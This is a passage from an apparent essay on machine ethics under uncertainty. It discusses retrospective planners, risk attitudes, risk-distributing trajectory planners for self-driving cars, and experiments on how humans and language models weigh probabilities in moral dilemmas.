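The 2023 test case is an automated university library. A student asks it for help the night before an exam, and the library detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data, or make no recommendation. If it recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. The student passes with probability 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.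 There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out their data was used.

Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of values:

| What counts morally | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of keeping quiet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| A pass is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| A pass is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |
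| Discovery matters immeasurably more than a pass | No common scale | No common scale | Keep quiet |
| A pass is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |

In the last case, every outcome of recommending the book involves misused data, so recommending has an acceptability of 0. Keeping quiet is indefensible only if the student fails, which happens with probability 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3. The machine therefore keeps quiet, although the library will probably be unable to defend that choice either.

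The first three verdicts agree with expected value, as verdicts always will when value is measured on a single scale. The action with the higher expected value can be defended against every attack by citing its better prospects. The other action has no such defence, and it is always open to attack because at least one of its outcomes is worse than the best outcome of the first action. The arguments therefore explain the decision in such cases without changing it.

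With several principles, the method can depart from expected value. Suppose the bridge robot has two principles of equal rank: push nobody, and let nobody already in the water drown. Hurrying is indefensible only if the robot pushes someone, because if the swimmer drowns anyway, the robot can reply that hurrying gave them the best chance. Waiting is indefensible whenever the swimmer drowns, which has a probability of 0.4. If the chance of a push is 0.2, hurrying has a 0.8 probability of being defensible and waiting has 0.6, so the robot hurries. If the chance of a push is 0.5, the probability for hurrying falls to 0.5, so the robot waits. A reason-based agent with a fixed ranking would do the same thing in both cases.

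This robot switches at 0.4 instead of 0.3 because of a weakness in the second question, which is only whether one action was more likely to violate the principle, not by how much. Suppose the probability that hurrying saves the swimmer falls from 0.9 to 0.61, and the chance of a push is 0.3. Hurrying now improves the swimmer's chances by only one percentage point, but that still makes waiting indefensible whenever the swimmer drowns, so the robot hurries, by 0.7 to 0.6. It exposes someone to a 0.3 chance of a deadly fall for almost no benefit to the swimmer. The weakness comes from the two questions, so Hansson's own procedure may avoid it.

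The immeasurable differences in the fourth case raise the problem with strict priority again. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that someone who ranked holidays immeasurably above apples would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

The program also accepts estimates in words, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "probable" means 75 per cent, give or take 12. This is a practical advantage because a robot with little experience of bridges could at least start with such estimates.

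### Retrospection over whole plans

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method from single actions to plans. Their planner uses a Markov decision process, as reinforcement learning does, but replaces the single reward with several moral theories. Each theory has its own measure of what matters, such as lives lost or laws broken, and the designer may rank the theories or leave them equal. The planner first discards every plan that another plan beats on at least one measure and matches on the rest. It then builds an argument from each possible course of events under the remaining plans and chooses the plan with the lowest total probability of indefensible results.

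The example is an old dilemma about theft. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal does not have her permission to take it. A delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits, so his probability of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 probability that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals.

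Suppose one theory minimises expected deaths, another forbids any chance of stealing, and they rank equally. Every result of stealing breaks the ban, so the probability of an indefensible result is 1 if Hal steals. If he waits, the result is indefensible only if he dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Hal therefore waits, although stealing would probably save lives. If the designer ranks the theory about deaths first, its preference for stealing blocks the attacks based on the ban, and Hal steals.

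These figures count each indefensible result once. The paper's formula instead multiplies a result's probability by the number of attacks on it. Stealing would then score 3, because three possible courses of waiting attack each theft. Hal would still wait, but a designer using this formula could change the scores in other cases just by dividing one course of events into several.

Kolker and colleagues ran their tests on a larger version of the dilemma. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without insulin. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for her. The planner chooses theft when Hal's welfare ranks above or equal to Carla's, and keeps Hal at home when Carla's ranks first.

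Adding an equally ranked ban on theft does not change the first verdict, although the ban prevailed in the two-hour version. It raises the score for indefensible results only from 0.109 to 0.237. The difference, 0.128, equals the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives two ten-minute steps (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4). This suggests that he usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything, so few results violate the ban. A supposedly absolute ban therefore counts for less when the agent is unlikely to get far enough to break it.

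The planner can also pursue ordinary goals within a budget that limits the expected cost of reaching them. Without a limit, a program that manages a company's investments ethically might give to charity until the company was bankrupt. The designer has to set this budget, and so has to decide how much the machine may spend on behaving morally.

The tests show that the planner responds sensibly to different rankings, but they cover only one dilemma, with 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. The method evaluates each course of events only from its end, whereas Hansson would also consider points along the way. If the robot knocked someone into the river and then rescued them, they might look unharmed at the end, unless the designer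 had recorded the push itself as a violation.

### Acting for one person or for many

Retrospection leaves open how cautious a machine should be when the action with the higher expected value also has the worse possible result. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected value to avoid risking a very bad result, for example by taking a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300.

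With money, expected utility theory can often explain this choice, because the first £100 may be worth more to someone than the next £200. The explanation does not work for lives if every life counts equally. Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that designers usually tell a machine what to value and then have it maximise the expected amount of that value. This makes the machine risk-neutral, often without anyone having considered the alternative.

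In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. The second has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. A risk-neutral centre would choose the second even if the chance of success there were only 34 per cent, because the expected value would still be 1.02 lives.

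Insisting on the safe option starts to seem unreasonable when someone must settle a hundred such cases at once. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent.

Another example is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, however, the expected number of deaths is 300 if the car stays in lane and 200 if it changes lanes.

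Thoma concludes that the right attitude to risk depends on whose decision the machine is making. If it stands in for an individual user, it should sometimes be risk-averse, and users could perhaps choose its attitude to risk. When the designer does not know a user's attitude, one attractive principle is to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If the machine stands in for the designers or regulators who answer for thousands of such choices, it should be risk-neutral.

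The same division can arise in the bridge dilemma. If the chance of a push is 0.28, hurrying leads to 0.38 expected deaths and waiting to 0.40, but only hurrying can kill two people. Someone who considered two deaths in one accident three times as bad as one would score hurrying at about 0.41, which is worse than 0.40 for waiting, and so would wait. Over 10,000 such dilemmas, the operator would expect about 200 more deaths if the robots waited than if they hurried.

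The argument for risk neutrality is limited when the risky option has only a small advantage, because it then takes a very large number of cases to make it nearly certain that the risky policy saves more people overall. If the chance of success at the second accident is 34 per cent, the risky policy still has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people over a hundred cases. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take roughly 27,000 cases.

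Thoma also assumes that the cases are independent, but they may not be if the machines run the same software. If one hidden fault determined whether the rescue succeeded in all hundred cases, the risky policy would save either 300 people or nobody. The operator would then face the original gamble on a larger scale, and caution would be as reasonable as before.

Both points of view have moral drawbacks. If cars are as cautious as their owners want, more people will almost certainly die in total. If they follow the designer's calculations, an owner may have to live with a death caused by a choice they would have rejected. Thoma therefore doubts that users and designers can simply share responsibility, since a choice that one can justify may be unjustifiable from the other's position. The pedestrian and the swimmer are usually neither users nor designers, so a designer who considers only the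 user's attitude to risk leaves out the people in most danger.

### Crashes as a problem of risk management

Discussions of self-driving cars often begin with a version of the trolley problem, in which a car must choose between two certain deaths. Advocates of risk management reply that the outcome of a real manoeuvre can hardly ever be predicted with certainty. They add that ordinary decisions, such as how much room to give a cyclist, also determine who is in danger.

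Suppose a car calculates an 80 per cent chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian there would have a 50 per cent chance of stepping into the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 40 per cent chance of hitting someone. Changing lanes would avoid this but carry a 1 per cent chance of hitting a vehicle in its blind spot. The car should change lanes unless hitting the vehicle would be more than 40 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian.

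A car that follows ranked rules without considering probabilities can behave like the robot that attempts an almost hopeless rescue. If its highest duty is to avoid hitting other vehicles, it may accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of squeezing past one, even though braking would lead to a gentle bump. In European Scientist, the business ethics researcher Franziska Poszler says that traditional ethical theories led to a dead end because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. Probabilities allow finer distinctions between the options.

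But reducing total harm is not always fair. If a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, hitting the one with the helmet minimizes expected harm. A car that keeps further from trucks than from small cars may prevent serious crashes by moving some of the danger onto people in small cars, who never agreed to it. A planner therefore also needs principles for distributing risk.

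### A planner that distributes risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built such principles into a planner. At every time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. It discards the paths that fail certain requirements, gives each remaining path a penalty score and follows the one with the lowest score.

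The risk to a person is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the two fits what people want, according to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), whose survey participants cared about both the probability and the severity of collisions.

Geisslinger and colleagues use American crash data to estimate harm. Their model uses the speeds and masses of the parties, the angle of the collision, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the difference in mass means that the formula assigns the cyclist about 94 per cent of the total change in speed. The researchers leave out age and gender, which they say is in line with the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries.

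Five principles then guide the choice of path:

- The maximum acceptable risk is a limit that the car may exceed only if no path stays below it.
- The Bayes principle favours the lowest average risk.
- The equality principle favours the smallest average difference between any two people's risks.
- The maximin principle favours the path whose worst possible harm is least bad, however unlikely that harm is.
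- The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks for people who are responsible for them, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The planner combines the last four into a single cost,

J = w_B(J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M,

where J_B is the average risk, J_R the discount for responsibility, J_E the average difference in risk and J_M the worst possible harm raised to a power γ of at least 1. The weights w determine how much each principle counts. If a path within the limit is available, the planner also considers speed and comfort.

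In an invented example, a car is going too fast to stay behind a cyclist, though nobody has broken a rule. Passing close to the cyclist has a 2 per cent chance of a collision, which would cause a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist and 0.05 to the car's passenger. Swinging wide has a 1 per cent chance of a head-on crash, which would cause a harm of 0.6 each to the passenger and an oncoming driver.

| Measure | Pass close | Swing wide | Better path |
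|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk to the three people | 0.0037 | 0.0040 | Pass close |
| Average difference in risk | 0.0067 | 0.0040 | Swing wide |
| Worst possible harm | 0.5 | 0.6 | Pass close |

With equal weights, the value of γ determines whether the car endangers the cyclist or the oncoming driver. The car picks the option with the lower score. If γ is 11, passing close scores 0.0108 and swinging wide scores 0.0116, so the car passes close. If γ is 12, the scores are 0.0106 and 0.0102, so the car swings wide. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ as a discount because the maximin principle leaves out how unlikely the worst harm usually is.

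If the car had been able to stay behind the cyclist, a limit of 0.005 would have ruled out both ways of overtaking, since each exposes somebody to a higher risk than that. With a limit of 0.02, both would have been permissible, and the car might have overtaken to save time. A reason-based agent with rules against hitting cyclists and oncoming cars cannot represent how much danger is acceptable for a faster journey.

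The paper's formula divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility discount. With three road users, any discount above one third would therefore reward the car for endangering a rule-breaker. The paper's explanation makes clear that the designers intended the opposite, and dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would correct the formula.

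Equality can also lead to an unattractive result. Suppose the chance of a push on the bridge is 0.4. Hurrying gives the swimmer a 0.1 risk of death and the person on the bridge a 0.4 risk, while waiting gives the swimmer a 0.4 risk and the other person none. Waiting has the lower average risk, 0.20 against 0.25, but a larger difference between the two people, 0.4 against 0.3. If the two principles count equally, hurrying scores 0.55 and waiting 0.60, where lower is better. The robot therefore hurries, partly because endangering someone who was safe makes the risks more equal. It would still hurry until the chance of a push reached about 0.43.

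Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a selfish one, which protected only its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less.

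The accidents in the simulation support this less clearly. The total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in their estimates and the small number of accidents. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the tests left out the responsibility principle. TUM (2023), the designers' university in Munich, reported that it had validated the software only in simulations and planned to try it on the road with a research vehicle.

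### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. When an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the manoeuvre may be safe by the car's estimate, but the other driver cannot predict it. They also cite criticism that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of their principles out of context and that these principles can conflict.

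Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner calculates the expected severity of a collision twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road users and once using their likely uncertainty about the car. It can minimise the risk to the car, the risk to others or the average of the two, which they call the egoistic, altruistic and collective perspectives.

The tests covered 683 scenarios with junctions, merging traffic and motorways. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the risk to its own car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It put its own car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

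In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not. A rule such as "give way if another vehicle is close" would treat both situations the same unless it included a measure of how predictable the car was.

Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict what an automated car will do are still at an early stage. Their simulated drivers also did not react to the car. The results therefore show how the planner would divide risk if it had good estimates of what others expect, and a real car would first need those estimates.

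The collective planner gives its passenger no special protection, which is a moral choice. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) treat this as a problem of competing claims. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more seriously a collision would injure them. Passengers may have an additional claim, because they expect a car acting for them to be somewhat partial to them. Designers choose a "moral profile" that determines how the car responds to these claims, and Evans and colleagues deliberately do not recommend one.

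### What official guidance leaves open

Official guidance on automated driving supports weighing risks, at least as Geisslinger and colleagues describe it. An expert group of the European Commission regards dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management and recommends "shared ethical principles in risk management". It also wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. Germany's ethics code for automated driving supports "balancing risks". A 2020 framework document from a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk".

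None of these phrases gives a figure for tolerable risk or a way to trade a lower total risk against a fairer distribution. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a first guide to the limit, but expect the public to demand considerably more from a machine. They leave both the limit and the weights open because they think all road users should agree on them and that different countries may want different values. A car needs these numbers before it can drive, so without such an agreement its manufacturer has to choose them.

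## Whether human judges take probabilities into account

A reason-based agent will receive seemingly contradictory lessons if its moral judges accept an action at some odds and object to it at others.

Human judges may take probabilities into account even if their verdicts don't change in proportion to the probabilities, as they would in an expected-value calculation. They may also respond to probabilities without believing, on reflection, that they should.

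### Surveys about traffic

In 2021 Krügel and Matthias Uhl surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw one of 29 pictures of a self-driving car between two other vehicles and set the car's position on a 99-step slider. The closer the car drove to either vehicle, the more likely it was to hit that vehicle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest total chance of a collision.

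When each of the other cars had one passenger, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more passengers, they moved the self-driving car away from it by about 2.2 steps for each extra passenger. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted line gives a position about 11 steps off centre. Participants therefore accepted a higher overall chance of a collision in return for a lower chance of the deadliest one.

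Participants did not ignore probability either, since someone who cared only about the larger group would have driven right beside the smaller one. But an average of 11 steps could come from a few people who drove there and many who stayed in the middle. Participants also saw the collision risks as coloured bars without numbers, so we cannot tell from the survey whether they weighed those risks in proportion to their size.

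Some participants had to imagine riding in the self-driving car. They accepted some added danger to themselves to protect others, moving the car by 1.6 steps per extra passenger, which is not significantly different from 2.2. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for the car, so confusion probably does not explain this. Earlier surveys, in which the deaths were certain, had found that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but prefer to own one that protects them.

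Nobody in the survey was in real danger, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating it with participants' money at stake. An experiment by David Dickinson is somewhat reassuring, because people's earlier hypothetical choices helped predict what they did in a trolley problem with real consequences.

The sample is also limited because Krügel and Uhl recruited 4,104 people but excluded more than half of them for getting at least one of two questions about the task wrong. Anyone who wants to use the general public's judgments to teach a robot about risk should expect a similar problem.

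The main result seems to hold outside Germany. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) studied almost 11,000 people in eight countries. The vast majority in every country did not simply minimise the probability of an accident, and preferences were very similar across cultures.

These surveys varied who was in danger, whereas earlier experiments with 1,011 Americans, which Krügel summarises, varied the probabilities. In the standard trolley problem, 92 per cent of participants wanted to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting away, 91 per cent still wanted to. The share fell gradually as that chance rose, reaching 49 per cent when the chance was 80 per cent.

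At that point the five face a 0.2 chance of death, so either choice leads to one expected death, and an even split is unsurprising. But if everyone had minimised expected deaths, the share who would divert the trolley should have stayed high until then. When the five face a 0.5 chance of death, for instance, diverting the trolley leads to one expected death and doing nothing leads to 2.5. Since support for diverting was already falling, some people evidently wanted a larger reduction in expected deaths before they would divert the trolley towards someone.

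People gave almost the same answers in a scenario where a self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one, and every chance of death was a hundred times smaller.

Each participant judged only one case, so the gradual change was observed only across the group. Every participant might switch abruptly at some personal threshold, the kind of switch Dargasz objects to in machines. A robot that followed the majority would also switch abruptly, when support fell below half.

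*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In one, a car could brake in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit someone. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, and less when the probabilities were unknown. They also tended to treat braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even where it did not minimise the expected loss.

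### Whether the response is proportional

Experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save people only by harming others, test proportion more directly. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) told online participants about Bob, who can destroy a stray missile before it hits a house. Depending on the version, the explosion will or may kill people in a field below. Participants rated whether Bob should act, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

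One experiment, with 616 participants, varied the chance of killing people but adjusted the number at risk to keep the expected deaths the same. For example, some participants read that Bob would certainly kill one person to save five, and others that he had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 to save five. The average ratings were 2.81 and 3.17 respectively. Across all versions, the probability of harm had no significant effect (partial eta squared 0.009, or about 1 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors). The ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost had an effect of about 7 per cent on the same measure. A judge who multiplied probabilities by deaths would produce this pattern.

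Another 603 participants read versions in which the explosion would certainly kill someone but the missile might miss the house. The number of people in the house again varied so that the expected benefit stayed the same. This time the probability had a larger effect (0.105) than the ratio (0.013). The average rating rose from −0.41 when the missile had a 1 per cent chance of hitting the house to 2.62 when it was certain to hit it. People were much less willing to kill for an uncertain benefit, even when the expected benefit was equal.

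Here, it was uncertain whether the people in the house needed saving. In a 2010 experiment, Shenhav and Greene varied a similar probability, the chance that a trapped group would escape unaided. In the bridge case, this corresponds to the chance that the swimmer would survive without help. The chance that the robot will reach the swimmer in time is a different probability, and judges might treat it differently.

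The missile experiments also count against strict priority as a description of most people's views. In the experiment on uncertain harm, the share of participants who wanted Bob to act rose from 72 per cent when he would save 1.25 expected lives for each one lost to 88 per cent when he would save five. Someone who minimised expected deaths would act in every version, and someone who refused any risk of killing would never act, so at least some participants followed neither rule. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people's judgements fit threshold deontology, on which a duty not to kill holds until enough good is at stake, and a fixed ranking of two rules cannot represent such a threshold.

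In other experiments, people clearly did not weigh even harm in proportion to its probability. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,019 people about plans to save two people or to reduce the danger to a group. In half of the versions, the plan would certainly save two people but raise the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. This increase adds one expected death, whatever the initial risk.

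| Risk to the four bystanders | Average rating of the plan |
|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 25 per cent | 1.55 |
| Rises from 25 to 50 per cent | 1.19 |
| Rises from 50 to 75 per cent | 0.89 |
| Rises from 75 to 100 per cent | −0.55 |

The effect was modest (r = 0.25), but it conflicts with Oddie and Milne's premise that an extra 0.01 of probability should count the same anywhere on the scale. In the remaining versions, where the plan killed one person to lower the risk for a group of eight by 25 points, the starting risk made no significant difference.

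In a further experiment with 329 people, the final level of risk strongly affected the ratings (r = 0.39), but the size of the increase did not significantly affect them. Participants rated an increase of 50 points about the same as one of 25, although it adds twice as many expected deaths. The result was similar among the 235 who correctly remembered both the starting and final risk, so inattention does not explain it.

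The two sets of findings may be compatible. In the missile experiments, the people in the field started with no risk, and the number of possible victims fell as the probability rose. A dislike of near-certain death could have offset a dislike of large death tolls, keeping the ratings level without participants multiplying the number of victims by the probability.

### What people endorse on reflection

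Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether people stand by these judgements by having 395 participants rate one plan alone and then compare two. Each plan would save the same two people. In one comparison, four bystanders were safe and another four faced an 85 per cent risk of death. One plan would raise the safe group's risk from 0 to 85 per cent, and the other would raise the endangered group's risk from 85 to 100 per cent.

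The first plan gives each of the eight bystanders an 85 per cent risk of death, or 6.8 expected deaths in total. The other leads to four. When each participant rated only one plan, the plans' average ratings did not differ significantly. When participants saw both, they preferred the plan with 6.8 expected deaths.

When the figure was 95 per cent instead of 85, participants who saw only one plan clearly favoured the smaller increase. Participants who compared both plans did not show this preference, although the expected deaths were 7.6 and 4. Comparing the plans therefore moved people's judgements further from expected value.

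Ryazanov and colleagues treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgements, which is reasonable because participants could see exactly what differed. But the comparison may have drawn attention to the figure "100%", and participants gave higher ratings to whichever type of plan they had seen first. None of these experiments asked people directly whether probabilities ought to affect moral decisions, so the evidence on that point is indirect. It suggests that people endorse taking probabilities into account, but not in the way that expected-value calculations do.

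### Language models as judges

A language model could comment on far more cases than a human judge. Researchers seem to have done little to test whether such models change their moral verdicts when only the probabilities change. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models were not consistently consequentialist or deontological. It recommends that future tests vary the probability of success in a dilemma about stealing a drug.

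The closest evidence comes from *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which compared models' verdicts on 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict both times in 84 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 88 per cent. The models agreed with human votes on quick, intuitive judgements between 62 and 88 per cent of the time. Information about outcomes therefore changes some verdicts, but these results do not show how a model would respond if a push became twice as likely.

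Morally irrelevant details also change models' answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant material to ambiguous dilemmas shifted the probability that a model would choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. If a model became 15 points less likely to approve of hurrying when the chance of a push rose from 0.2 to 0.5, researchers would have to repeat the test with irrelevant changes of wording before they could attribute the drop to the higher chance of a push.

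Wording also affects blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models assigned more blame when narrators criticised themselves, and that narrators' attempts to justify themselves tended to backfire. If a model judged the bridge robot from the robot's own written report, the report's phrasing could affect which rule the robot learned.

### What a robot would learn from these judges

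The human studies suggest that a judge's objections will often depend on the odds, so the robot would sometimes record conflicting rankings.

Disagreement between people would add to the confusion. In the trolley experiments, two participants chosen at random would disagree about 15 per cent of the time when all the deaths were certain, and about half the time when the five had an 80 per cent chance of escape. If several people acted as judges, the robot's labels would not show whether a new verdict reflected different odds or a different person.

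Human judges may take probabilities into account even when the training cases leave them out. In seven studies with 968 participants, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*, found that when outcomes are described as certain, people substitute their own estimates of how likely those outcomes are, and that these estimates influence their moral judgements. A judge who reads that every collision pushes someone off the bridge may not fully believe it. The ranking the robot learns would then depend partly on the judge's unrecorded estimate of the odds.

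When the judge speaks also matters. In the other experiment by Meder and colleagues, participants evaluated a car after it had hit someone. Hindsight and the bad outcome affected their view of swerving more than their view of staying in the lane. A moral judge likewise comments after the robot has acted. If the judge has seen someone fall, the robot may learn to treat a reasonable risk as wrong because it turned out badly. Designers could reduce this problem by showing the judge the situation and the chosen action but not the result.

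Even feedback free of these problems could not settle what the robot ought to do. Krügel reports that philosophers object to basing machine ethics on surveys because surveys collect preferences without the arguments for them, preferences can be racist, and people's views may change once they have experience with the machines. The comparison between 6.8 and 4 expected deaths illustrates the first objection. Someone might defend the participants' choice as concern for people already in grave danger, but we cannot tell from the ratings whether anyone had that reason or whether it justifies 2.8 more expected deaths.

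Moral judgements can still count as evidence. Ryazanov and colleagues favour reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, and they deny that a majority's approval makes an action permissible. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that dilemmas whose outcomes are certain can help to identify what matters, such as whether a machine kills someone or lets them die, but do not show how to combine those considerations when several outcomes are possible. On this view, a robot that relied only on a person's judgements about such dilemmas would still need guidance about risk.

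Krügel and Uhl give their survey results more authority. They suggest that a driving program trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a form of collective agreement to the risks. People make these judgements calmly, before they know whose safety is at stake.

The survey participants' approval does not show that the person who bears the risk has consented. Participants moved the car toward the vehicle with one passenger, who may never have agreed to this. A defender could reply with the contractualist argument from equal chances, since someone equally likely to occupy any of the six seats has a five in six chance of being in the fuller car. But that argument does not depend on the survey's results, and a commuter who always drives alone has little reason to accept it.
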